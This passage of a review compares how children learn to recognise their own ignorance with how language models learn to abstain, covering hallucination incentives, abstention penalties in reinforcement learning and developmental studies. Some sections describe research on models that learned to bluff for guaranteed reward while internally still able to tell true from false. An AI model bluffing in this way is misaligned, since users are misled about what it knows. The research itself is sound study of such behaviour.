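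Language models are rarely penalized for a wrong answer beyond losing a point. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement was a clear sign that it didn't know, but each answer by itself looked like a fact.

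Kalai and colleagues explain such errors in two stages. Pre-training produces some of them even if the training text contains no mistakes. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only by having seen it, preferably many times. Their mathematical analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pre-trained model whose probabilities match the text well will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know," but its probabilities would then match the text poorly.

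Post-training could teach the model to abstain in these cases, but the usual tests work like a binary reward and give no credit for abstaining or for asking the user to clarify a question. If two models have identical knowledge, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that admits when it is unsure, so developers who want to lead the rankings have an incentive to build the one that guesses.

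Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, which uses a scoring guide, gave "I don't know" partial credit but might still score it below a fair answer containing errors. They compared the models to students who bluff in exams. People eventually learn outside school that bluffing can be embarrassing, but models continue to be evaluated with exam-like tests.

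This account of incentives explains well why guessing persists, but it doesn't measure how much of any particular model's guessing they cause. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce evidence that a model's uncertainty can be informative before post-training. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pre-training, but less closely after reinforcement learning. In that case, a penalty might only need to bring out distinctions the model could already make.

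### How large should the penalty be?

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L*. A model whose chance of being right is *p* earns this on average by answering:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means when:

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

A threshold of *t* requires a penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*), so a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) The three-point penalty in the Swiss studies therefore sets the children's threshold at 75%. Unlike the confidence-scoring rewards that Damani and colleagues used, this kind of penalty doesn't require the learner to state a confidence level as a number.

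Rewarding "I don't know" also raises how confident a learner should be before answering. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and an abstention scores *a*. If the learner has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is 2*p* − 1, so it should answer only when *p* is above (1 + *a*) / 2. A reward of 0.3 for abstaining sets that threshold at 65%.

Kalai and colleagues propose that ordinary tests state the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. Some exams for people already work this way, including India's engineering entrance exams and, formerly, the American SAT. When the instructions state the penalty, one model can adjust to every test. Otherwise, a model has no basis for setting how confident it must be before it answers, and a cautious model will do better on some tests and a bold one on others. The Swiss children also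 had the payoffs explained to them before they decided which answers to keep, whereas a model that receives penalties only as a training reward gets no such explanation.

### One penalty, many problems

The threshold describes what an ideal learner should do with each question, but reinforcement learning may not produce that learner. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on grade-school arithmetic word problems. The instructions let it write "I don't know" if it wasn't sure but didn't mention the penalty for wrong answers. Before training, it abstained on 2% of problems and got 70.1% of its answers right. At that success rate, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the penalty is 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.34.

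The researchers trained copies of the model with penalties on either side of this figure and tested each on 500 new problems:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Chance of being right needed to answer | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

The models nearly always answered or nearly always abstained, so they were mostly making one decision about arithmetic problems rather than judging each one separately. With the largest penalty, they declined even the problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts, where answering would almost certainly have been the better choice. With the smaller penalties, they still answered most of the problems on which their chance of being right was below the threshold.

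The training method is part of the explanation. The algorithm takes eight responses to the same problem, compares their rewards with the group's average and makes the better ones more likely. With a penalty of 9.4, a model that is right 70% of the time loses about 2.1 points on average by answering, so training on most problems makes "I don't know" much more likely. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so an adjustment made for one also changes its behaviour on others. Training on easy problems makes answering more likely, but only while the eight responses include both answers and abstentions. Once all eight say "I don't know," they earn the same reward, so the algorithm has no better response to reinforce. In both runs with the largest penalty, the model stopped answering within 80 training steps.

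The run with a penalty of 2.9 shows that a learner can also avoid penalties by improving. At the start, the model's 70% accuracy was below the 75% it needed, so abstaining would have scored better on average. But its accuracy on the problems it answered rose past 75% within 40 steps, and it kept answering. Most of this gain was probably real improvement rather than a result of skipping hard problems, because accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in a run with the smallest penalty, where the model skipped hardly any. With the 2.9 penalty, the model was still somewhat selective, declining 11% of the problems that the original model had solved at most five times in eight and 1% of the rest.

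This is close to Bjorklund's argument about children, because a model gets feedback it can improve from only if it keeps answering. In other experiments, Bottman and Oblomkov found that trying isn't enough without informative feedback. They gave a slightly larger model logic puzzles in which it had to decide whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. Saying that it followed earned a fixed reward, even without a valid proof. Saying that it didn't follow earned a reward only if the model also listed everything that did follow and a checker accepted the list. When the conclusion didn't follow, the model could therefore bluff for a guaranteed reward or attempt the list and risk getting nothing.

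In some runs, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. When the model kept attempting lists throughout, its success rate rose from 77% to about 87% with the checker and stayed at 77% with the lottery. They also ran nine matched pairs in which bluffing earned more reward at the start. Five of the nine models trained with the checker were still mostly honest at the end, while all nine trained with the lottery ended up bluffing.

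Models that had learned to bluff on these puzzles still had the information they needed to be honest. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the model's internal activity before training and applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. It still separated the two kinds of puzzle, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The reward had changed the models' answers much more than their ability to distinguish the puzzles. If the same is true of the arithmetic models that declined everything, which the researchers didn't test, changing the reward might get them to answer again.

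Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with generous rewards and making them harsher once the model has improved. On harder logic puzzles, models trained on the harsh reward from the start gave the honest verdict on only 20% to 47% of the relevant puzzles by the end of training, while models first trained on a more favourable reward ended at 78% to 82%. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty and raise it. Children may get a similar advantage from early practice, when most mistakes have minor consequences.

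### Paying models to say "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four answers plus "I Don't Know." A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and the researchers varied the reward for abstaining. Before training and without the option to abstain, IBM's Granite model got 46.8% of the questions right and Alibaba's Qwen model got 67.5%.

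| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right needed to answer | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at the lowest reward abstaining is never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. As the reward rose, Granite's behaviour changed abruptly when the threshold passed its average accuracy of about 47%, much as the arithmetic model's did. At the highest reward, 0.3, it declined every question. But when the reward was 0, it had answered a few questions and got about 71% of them right. Answering just those questions at the highest reward would have earned it about 0.43 each,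 more than the 0.3 it got for abstaining.

Qwen's results are better evidence of monitoring. With a reward of 0.3, its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% and its right answers from 67.5% to 48%. The proportion of right answers among those it gave rose from 67.5% to 82%, whereas random abstention would have left it unchanged. If training changed only which questions Qwen answered, a little under half of the answers it withheld would have been right, which is below the 65% needed to make them worth giving. The test contained only about 100 questions, so small differences between runs mean little, but this difference is fairly large.

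A reward for abstaining can't work if the model never abstains, because the algorithm only strengthens behaviour that occurs. On mathematics problems without multiple-choice options, Granite responded "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training with this reward and never afterwards. Jha and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration. Abstaining also had little advantage, since training raised Granite's accuracy to 66% and answering gives a higher average reward than abstaining once accuracy exceeds 37.5%.

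To get abstention started, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples with a random 30% of the right answers replaced by "I don't know." This resembles telling a child that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 39%. It made fewer mistakes than the original model, but compared with the version that never abstained, it gave 31 fewer right answers and only 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems.

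Another version was fine-tuned to say "I don't know" specifically on questions the original model had got wrong. On mathematics, only 39% of the answers it still gave were right, compared with 46% for the original model when that model could also abstain, so it had learned the reply without learning when to use it. Jha and colleagues suspect that too many of its fine-tuning examples, about 60%, were "I don't know" replies, and that reinforcement learning couldn't undo the effect.

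### How often do current models hold back?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has built a test that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A model gains points for right answers, loses points for wrong ones and is not penalized for declining. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0. This amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, equal to the gain from a right one, so answering raises a model's expected score when its chance of being right is above 50%.

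When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, leading models scored only slightly above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67. This version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the progress is larger than these figures suggest.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

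When a model doesn't answer a question correctly, it may give a wrong answer, decline, or answer only in part. This rate is the share of those cases in which it gives a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon, on its medium setting, has the lowest rate at 4%. Gemini 4 Argon also rounds to 4%, and LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%.

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, because right answers don't enter the formula. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. A low rate also doesn't show that a model can tell when it is wrong. Suppose a model would get half of 100 questions right, but it declines 90 of them at random. If it gets 5 of the other 10 wrong, its hallucination rate is 5 / 95, or about 5%, even though it can't tell which of its answers are right. We also can't infer from the rate whether penalties in training made a model cautious, since the test measures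 only finished models.

Claude Fable 5.2 instead gets its high score by answering 79% of the questions correctly, the most of any model. Its score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% wrongly and declines or partly answers the other 9%, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Some of those wrong answers may have been reasonable guesses, because answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is better than even. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, its score would fall to about 43. A hypothetical model that got only 50% right but had a hallucination rate of 4% would then score slightly higher, at 44.

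## How much of the improvement is maturation?

Brain growth probably explains some of the improvement in children's monitoring, but no study has separated it from experience well enough to say how much. During the same few years, children also learn thousands of words, start school and get many answers wrong. Growth and experience are easier to separate in language models, because researchers can change a model's size without changing its training data. Larger models tend to be better calibrated after pre-training, but later training also affects whether the finished model responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

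### What a maturation claim says

An ability matures when it improves mainly because the child grows, and much less because of particular lessons. If monitoring matures, children from very different families and schools should improve at about the same age, and training younger children should achieve little. The child still needs ordinary experience, since she can't judge her answers until she has answered some questions.

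Eight-year-olds monitor their knowledge better than four-year-olds, but maturation may not be the reason, because the older children have also had four more years of conversation, correction and tests. Following the same children over time doesn't separate maturation from experience, because they gain experience as they age. Bayard and colleagues' comparison suggested that practice at the task wasn't the main reason children's confidence ratings improved over a year, but the children had also spent that year at school.

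A failed training experiment is weak evidence for maturation too. In Kolloff and colleagues' experiment, twelve sessions of feedback did little for six-year-olds, perhaps because their brains weren't ready, or because the lessons were too short or confusing. Late success on one task also doesn't mean that the ability develops late. Meyer and colleagues found that many three-year-olds would admit to partial ignorance, which children in earlier experiments had rarely done before six. Maturation can't explain why these three-year-olds did better than the three-year-olds in earlier experiments, since they were the same age.

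Age comparisons can also confuse monitoring with knowledge, because older children usually do better on the task. *The development of metacognitive ability in adolescence* avoided this with a visual task whose difficulty adjusted to each person, so that everyone was about equally accurate. Among 56 people aged 11 to 41, the ability to tell their own right answers from their wrong ones improved through adolescence and then levelled off. Knowing more about the subject can't explain that improvement, but years of general experience at judging one's own work could.

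### Do working memory and self-control explain it?

Executive function is the abilities people use to control their attention and behaviour. It includes working memory and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. Both rely on the frontal lobes, which develop slowly, and adults with frontal damage make many of the same mistakes that young children make about where their memories came from. Executive function is therefore a natural candidate for the part of monitoring that matures.

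Researchers followed 137 children, aged four to six, from a preschool in Head Start, the American programme for low-income families, into kindergarten. The children's uncertainty monitoring improved during the kindergarten year. Those who started with better executive function and larger vocabularies were better at monitoring uncertainty by the end of the year, as were those whose vocabularies had grown more.

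The result for executive function is what we'd expect if monitoring matures, but the result for vocabulary suggests that experience matters, since children learn words from other people. Words such as "sure" and "guess" might help a child notice her doubts, or they might only help her understand the question. It is also possible that neither ability improves monitoring and that some children were developing faster in every respect.

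It isn't clear whether monitoring or inhibitory control develops first. Symeonidou, Doherty and Ross (2025), in *Thinking about thinking*, tested 52 Scottish children three times at six-month intervals, starting at age three or four. The children rated how certain they were about what they had seen, as a measure of monitoring, and played games that required inhibitory control, such as obeying a nice knight while ignoring a mean dragon. Children with better monitoring went on to have better inhibitory control. Symeonidou and colleagues also cite a study by Kälin and Roebers in which inhibitory control at age five or six predicted monitoring a year later. The two abilities may help each other, or the order may change with age, but 52 children are too few to settle this.

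The clearest test of age comes from a study of source monitoring. In *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, Earhart and Roberts (2014) taught 263 Canadian children aged four to eight about the human body, using both a live demonstration and a story illustrated with photographs. Four to seven days later, the children picked out pictures of things they remembered and sorted them by whether they came from the demonstration or the story. They also took tests of inhibitory control and working memory, including repeating strings of digits backwards.

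Children who were better at repeating digits backwards, a test of working memory, were also more accurate about sources, with a correlation of 0.27. But older children did better on both tests, which could produce this correlation even if working memory had nothing to do with source monitoring. When Earhart and Roberts controlled for age, the correlation fell to 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. None of the other executive function tests predicted source accuracy after controlling for age either.

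Working memory may still matter. With a sample of this size, the correlation of 0.10 that remains after controlling for age is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.2. If working memory grows with age and helps children compare sources, controlling for age also removes much of its effect. Age can't be the explanation itself, because it is only a stand-in for everything that changes as children get older. The result does mean that the original correlation of 0.27 can't be used as evidence for working memory in particular.

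Earhart and Roberts also varied how the children sorted the pictures. Half picked out the pictures that belonged to one source, then went through the rest for the other. The other half had both boxes in front of them and chose one for each picture. The table shows the percentage of pictures children assigned correctly, averaged over the demonstration and the story.

| Age | One source at a time | Both sources together |
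|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 56% | 70% |
| 6 | 66% | 79% |
| 7–8 | 77% | 79% |

Seeing both boxes helped the younger children a lot and the oldest hardly at all. It reduced the gap between the youngest and oldest groups from 21 percentage points to 9, and six-year-olds did as well as children a year or two older. Earhart and Roberts think the oldest children were already comparing the sources without help. More than half of the age difference in this task therefore seems to come from whether children think to compare the sources. Most of the younger children could do so when the task prompted them. Maturation might explain why older children compare the sources unprompted, but so might practice.

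### Growing older with and without school

Researchers can use school entry rules to partly separate age from experience. If a school admits children born by the end of August, a child born on August 31 starts a year before one born on September 2. The two are almost the same age, so average differences across many such pairs after that year should mostly come from school.

In *Disentangling age and schooling effects on inhibitory control development*, McKay, Wijeakumar and colleagues (2021) used a Scottish version of this rule. Parents of children born in January or February can send them to school at four and a half or wait another year. The researchers tested 80 children before any had started school and again a year later, when 40 had completed a year of school and 40 had stayed in kindergarten. The children had to respond to most signals but hold back on some, while a cap measured blood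 oxygen in the brain using near-infrared light.

The difference between the frontal brain's responses to mistakes and to correct answers changed more over the year in the children who had gone to school. McKay and colleagues note that school teachers give more direct feedback on accuracy than kindergarten teachers, which might make children more sensitive to errors. However, only 61 children made enough mistakes to be included in this analysis. Parents also chose which children to send to school, and they may have sent those who were developing faster. Noticing that one has just pressed a button by mistake is also simpler than doubting whether one knows an answer.

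Schooling also improves executive function. Petrova (2025), in *Formal schooling boosts executive functions beyond natural maturation*, reports a meta-analysis by Jamie Donenfeld and her colleagues, who combined 12 studies of about 1,611 children of similar ages with different amounts of schooling and found a small but consistent benefit from school. *Age- and Schooling-Related Effects on Executive Functions in Young Children* compared children born within four months of each other and found that both prekindergarten and kindergarten improved working memory. A link between executive function and monitoring therefore can't be attributed to brain growth alone.

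None of these studies asked children how sure they were of their answers. A cut-off study that asked this and compared discrimination between children with and without a year of school would test the maturation claim much more directly.

### What twins can tell us

A related question is how much genes contribute to differences between children, which twin studies can help answer. Identical twins share virtually all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait, genes probably contribute to it. In *Genetic and Environmental Factors of Non-Ability-Based Confidence*, Vogt, Zheng and colleagues (2022) studied 1,588 participants aged 7 to 15 in the Texas Twin Project. They measured how confident the children were in their abilities compared with how well they did on tests. Genetic differences accounted for only 9% to 28% of the variation in this over-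 or underconfidence.

Their measure resembles bias and gives little information about whether a child can tell her right answers from her wrong ones. *Knowing Ourselves Together*, a 2020 paper arguing that people learn explicit monitoring from their culture, noted that nobody had used twins to study this ability. Xiaohong Wan and his colleagues have since done so with adults. According to PsyPost's *Metacognitive abilities may be more influenced by environment than genetics*, they found that the family environment twins share mattered more than genes. This surprised the researchers, because twin studies have found a genetic contribution to nearly every other cognitive ability. But the effects were modest, and the study had limited statistical power.

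Even a precise estimate of heritability wouldn't show how much of the improvement is maturation, because twin studies explain why people differ from one another, not why nearly everyone improves. For example, walking clearly depends on physical growth, but genes explain little of the difference between five-year-olds who can walk and those who can't, because almost all of them can.

### What brain scans add

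If monitoring matures, it should improve along with particular changes in the brain. In *I know that I know nothing*, Filevich, Garcia Forlim and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 24 five- and six-year-olds to compare children who recognize their ignorance with children who don't. They also gave each child, twice, the game in which an experimenter shows the child two toys and hides one in a box. Nine children said both times that they didn't know which toy was in the box. Their cortex, the brain's outer layer, was thicker than the other 15 children's in part of the left frontal lobe just above the eyes.

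Nine is a very small number of children, and the groups may have differed in more than awareness of their ignorance. Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that a child's answer in this game depends partly on what she thinks the experimenter is asking. The thicker cortex might be associated with understanding the question or with general maturity just as easily as with monitoring.

Fandakova and colleagues (2017) had a much larger sample and followed children over time. In *Changes in ventromedial prefrontal and insular cortex support the development of metamemory*, they tested how well 145 children aged 7 to 12 and 31 adults could judge the accuracy of their memories. Of the children, 120 returned for a second assessment and 107 for a third, by which time they were 9 to 15. The researchers analysed 347 brain scans in all.

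The children's monitoring kept improving into adolescence. It improved more in those whose anterior insula, a region other research connects with noticing errors, thinned more and whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex thickened more. Thinning is a normal part of development, so it doesn't mean the region was getting worse.

Measuring change within each child makes it less likely that a lasting difference between children, such as family income, produced the result by itself. But a child whose brain is changing quickly may also be learning quickly, and learning can alter the brain. Draganski and colleagues (2004), in *Neuroplasticity*, found that adults who spent three months learning to juggle gained grey matter in areas that process motion, then lost some of it after they stopped practising. Several years of checking schoolwork might also change a child's brain.

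Fandakova and colleagues also found that better monitoring at the first assessment predicted higher intelligence at the third, and higher intelligence at the first predicted better monitoring at the third. Whatever drives the improvement doesn't seem to affect only monitoring. The study begins at age seven, after most of the early changes in question.

### What would maturation be in a model?

A language model's size, the length of its pre-training, and the order in which its abilities appear could be compared with maturation in children.

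In a language model, size is the closest counterpart to brain growth, because increasing it changes how much the model can learn but doesn't itself teach the model anything. An early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), compared models with up to 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the larger models' probabilities matched their accuracy more closely. Larger models were also better at judging whether an answer they had proposed was true. But the format mattered, as it does with children. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above."

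Longer pre-training is closer to experience, because the model gets a correction at every word. EleutherAI's Pythia models, released in 2023, range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. All were trained on the same text in the same order, and EleutherAI saved copies of each at many points during training. Researchers can therefore compare a small model and a large one with identical experience, or the same model with more and less experience, which psychologists can't do with children. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used these models in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* and found that larger size and longer training both generally improved calibration.

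Calibration alone is a poor measure of this development, because a model that has learned nothing and gives each of four options a 25% chance is already perfectly calibrated. As it starts to learn, its calibration could get worse even while its confidence becomes better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A study of development should therefore also measure this ability, called discrimination, preferably on questions that each model gets right equally often, as the adolescence study did with people.

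More recent work explains how pre-training could produce calibration without teaching models about confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, had models answer each question many times and grouped the answers by meaning. They used the share of answers in the most common group as the model's confidence. In models that had only been pre-trained, this share was close to the model's actual accuracy across a range of question-answering tests.

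Their explanation is that miscalibration leaves an easy improvement for the training algorithm to find. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance to continuations that turn out to be correct only 60% of the time. Treating this as a choice between two outcomes, its average penalty is:

0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.98

If it lowered the 90% to 60%, the penalty would fall to:

0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.67

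Training rewards a model for adjusting its confidence when a case calls for it, so a model that can recognize those cases will tend to adjust. The model learns calibration from a very large number of corrections, but because nobody set out to teach it, someone who saw only the finished model might think calibration had simply matured. Children might similarly learn to monitor their knowledge from everyday successes and failures, which would look like maturation to a researcher who saw only their ages.

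Pre-trained calibration is also easy to lose. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reinforcement learning damaged it, as did having the model reason in writing before answering. They suggest that a model can match its confidence to its accuracy only if it can already predict the distribution of its answers, which is hard before it has worked through the problem. A model's monitoring can therefore get worse in a later stage of training while its accuracy improves.

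In trained models, size also seems to matter less for declining to answer than for knowing the answer. LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion weights judging by its name, has one of the lowest hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis' test. This shows that a small model can respond "I don't know," though it may not monitor itself well.

The order in which abilities appear is the weakest similarity between children and models. Yax and colleagues' models first learned to predict how consistent their answers were, and only later how accurate their answers to the training questions were. The models stayed the same size during training, so a regular sequence can come from learning alone, perhaps because some patterns are easier to learn than others. The same could be true of children, who act on their doubts before they can report them.

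### Growing while learning

A child's brain develops while she is learning, so she has a smaller working memory for her first lessons than for later ones. The school studies suggest that this growth also depends partly on what she does. Developers normally choose a model's number of weights before training starts, and training on more text changes the values of those weights without adding new ones.

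Some developers, however, start with a smaller network and enlarge it during training, mainly to save computing time. Others extend the amount of text a model can consider at once. Meta, for example, trained its largest Llama 3 model on passages of about 8,000 word fragments and later raised the limit to 128,000 in six stages. This is a little like a growing working memory, although the number of weights stays the same.

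Neural network researchers have long asked whether a learner benefits from growing as it learns. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences with complicated grammar. The network failed when it had its full memory from the start, but succeeded when he first limited its memory to a few words and then gradually extended it. Elman suggested that children's limits might help them learn language. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, later found that similar networks could learn such sentences without starting small.

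Those experiments measured grammar, not confidence. To test whether growth helps monitoring, researchers could pre-train two models on the same text, one enlarged in steps during training and the other at its final size from the start. If the two were equally accurate but the growing model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, that would be evidence that the timing of growth matters, which is very hard to test in children.

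## What do asking for help and talking about knowledge contribute?

Asking for help gets a child information when she needs it, and talking with other people probably helps her recognise her doubts and put them into words. The evidence that talking has this effect is mostly indirect, at least for young children. Developers have trained language models to point out what is missing from a question, but in the clearest example nobody then supplies the missing information.

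### Looking to someone who knows

Infants of 20 months can turn to a parent when they have forgotten where a toy is. *I don't know but I know who to ask* (Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise, 2020) tested whether 12-month-olds look to the right person for help. Thirty infants sat at a table with two adults they had never met. A caregiver put a toy on the table and asked what it was. Both adults smiled and chatted to the infant, but one named the toy and the other said she didn't know. The adults did this with two familiar toys and two new ones.

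The caregiver then put out two new objects and asked which one went with an invented word. Both adults stayed silent for 15 seconds. Over six such trials, 69% of infants' first looks and 65% of all their looks went to the adult who had named the toys. She had received only 51% of their looks during the introductions, so infants weren't simply more interested in her.

An infant who looks at the knowledgeable adult may be asking her for the answer or just expecting her to speak. Bazhydai and colleagues think the infants were asking, because their preference for her didn't grow as they watched her give answers over repeated trials. The infants also showed no preference for her when the caregiver asked which of two familiar toys was the duck. But that was a single practice trial with usable data from 22 infants, and it was the first time the adults had fallen silent. The adults had been talking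 during the introductions, so infants had good reason then to look at whoever was speaking. The researchers point out that mixing familiar and unfamiliar objects across the silent trials would be a better test.

Even if infants were asking, they may not have understood why one adult knew more. In *Gaining knowledge via other minds*, four- and five-year-olds who could ask an adult to suggest what was in a box were no more likely to ask when she had seen inside it than when she hadn't. The infants had an easier clue, because they had just heard one adult give answers and the other give none.

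### From shrugs to "I don't know"

Toddlers begin to show their ignorance openly in the second year. Bazhydai and colleagues cite work by Harris, Bartz and Rowe in which 16-month-olds looked at their partner and signalled that they didn't know the name of a new object. In *Gesture and Meta-Ignorance*, Bartz, Rowe and colleagues (2017) followed 64 children from 14 to 42 months and looked for the gesture of holding both hands out to the side with the palms up. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* reports that a fifth of the children had used the gesture to signal ignorance by 22 months, and almost half by 42 months. Spoken statements such as "I don't know" appeared between 22 and 26 months and then increased rapidly.

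A toddler might say "I don't know" because she notices a gap in her knowledge, or because she has learned that it ends an unwelcome conversation. That may be why saying it more often didn't predict better monitoring in Leckey and colleagues' study.

*Growing Communicators* reports that toddlers in everyday settings sought information or help from their caregivers about five times an hour, in just over 8% of their interactions. At that rate, a toddler would make 50 requests in a ten-hour day, and in three days would make more requests than the 140 or so feedback messages each kindergartner received in Kolloff and colleagues' training study. The real number is probably lower, since there isn't always someone free to answer.

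*Children's questions* argues that such requests are an efficient way to learn, because the child gets specific information just when she notices she lacks it and may be especially ready to take it in. In the feedback experiments, the researchers chose the questions, so children often received feedback on answers they had never wondered about.

### Choosing what to find out

A child can also settle a doubt by looking for herself. Lapidow, Killeen and Walker (2022), in *Learning to recognize uncertainty vs. recognizing uncertainty to learn*, compared what four- and five-year-olds choose to explore with what they say they are sure of. The children saw three paper "windows" with shapes inside. One window was open, one had a bar across it, and one had a solid cover. The experimenter showed them a picture of a shape, such as a heart, and said that some windows held that shape and others a different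 one.

When 45 children could look behind just one window, 64% chose the covered one, 24% the barred one and 11% the open one. Another 43 children rated how sure they were that the heart was in each window. Their first ratings were nearly the same whether the heart was in plain view or they couldn't see it at all.

The experimenter then revealed the shapes and repeated the task twice with new ones. In one of the first two rounds, the shape behind the bar turned out to have a piece missing where the bar had covered it. The table shows how many children were "very sure" before and after this surprise.

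| | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Covered window | 60% | 33% |
| Barred window | 60% | 44% |
| Open window | 65% | 86% |

Lapidow and colleagues suggest that the surprise made children more aware of what they couldn't see. Nobody had told the children whether their ratings were sensible, so the improvement didn't come from metacognitive feedback. But every child saw the surprise, so the study has no comparison group to show that it caused the change. In the other early round, children found a different shape behind the covered window, which could have taught them the same lesson without surprising them. Confidence also fell most clearly for the covered window, and the fall wasn't statistically significant for the barred window, where the surprise happened.

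Some children may just have been working out what the question meant. In the first round, seven of the 43 said they were "not sure at all" about a shape in full view.

The exploration result is compatible with an early sense of uncertainty, but it also has a simpler explanation. Looking behind the open window would have shown the children nothing new, and uncovering something hidden is fun, so they may have preferred what was hidden without noticing that they were uncertain.

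### Do children learn about doubt from other people?

Cecilia Heyes and her colleagues argue in *Knowing Ourselves Together* that people learn explicit monitoring largely from one another. They accept that infants may inherit a basic capacity to register uncertainty, but say that other people teach the child to recognise the feeling, work out what it means and tell others about it.

Recognising uncertainty takes practice because other feelings resemble it. Someone who is afraid of a bear has to distinguish her fear from doubt about whether she saw one. Heyes and her colleagues suggest that games such as peek-a-boo help, since the child can see a face one moment and not the next, while an adult labels each experience differently. Later, a teacher may warn the child that an obvious answer on a reading test could be a trap, which teaches the child that an easy answer isn't always right.

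To share doubt usefully, people also need to agree on what their words for confidence mean. If "sure" means an 85% chance to the speaker and 60% to the listener, the listener will trust the speaker too little. In laboratory tasks, groups that coordinated their expressions of confidence better also made more accurate joint decisions.

Conversation can help even when nobody knows the answer. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) describes experiments in which people detected sensory signals more accurately after discussing what they had perceived, without receiving objective feedback. Disagreement may be especially useful to someone who judges answers by how consistently they come to mind. If one person always names Sydney as Australia's capital and another names Canberra, their disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, even if both feel sure.

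The best evidence that people can learn monitoring from others comes from training studies. *Knowing Ourselves Together* describes an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which feedback on confidence in a perceptual task improved calibration in a memory task as well. In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to learn mindfulness meditation or nutrition, and the meditation group became better at telling right answers from wrong ones on a memory test. These results show that teaching can improve monitoring, but children might still develop it mainly through their own successes and failures.

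Heyes and her colleagues predict that children will monitor their own knowledge better if their parents ask things like "Are you sure?" more often. They base this on studies linking mothers' talk about mental states to children's understanding of minds. Geurten and Léonard (2023), in *Relations between parental metacognitive talk and children's early metacognition and memory*, studied what parents say to help their children monitor and regulate their own thinking. According to Geurten and Picard (2025), the amount of such talk during a play session was related to children's memory performance at ages two and a half to four and a half.

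Remembering something is different from knowing how well one remembers it. A correlation also can't show that the talk helped, because a child who hesitates may prompt her parent to ask whether she is sure. Family circumstances could matter too, since *Metacognition as a mediator of the relation between family SES and language* found that socioeconomic status was associated with metacognition at ages five and six. A more convincing study would coach randomly chosen parents to talk about doubt, then test months later whether their children's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

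Comparisons between cultures don't settle the matter either. Heyes and her colleagues cite evidence that students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. This is a difference in average confidence, not in the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It may reflect how people in each place prefer to speak, although brain imaging suggests this isn't the whole explanation.

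*Memory monitoring and control in Japanese and German preschoolers* (Kim, Senju and colleagues, 2021) used a task much like Hembacher and Ghetti's and reported similarities between the two groups. This is only weak evidence against cultural learning, because adults in both countries presumably talk to children about knowing and not knowing.

### Objections to the cultural account

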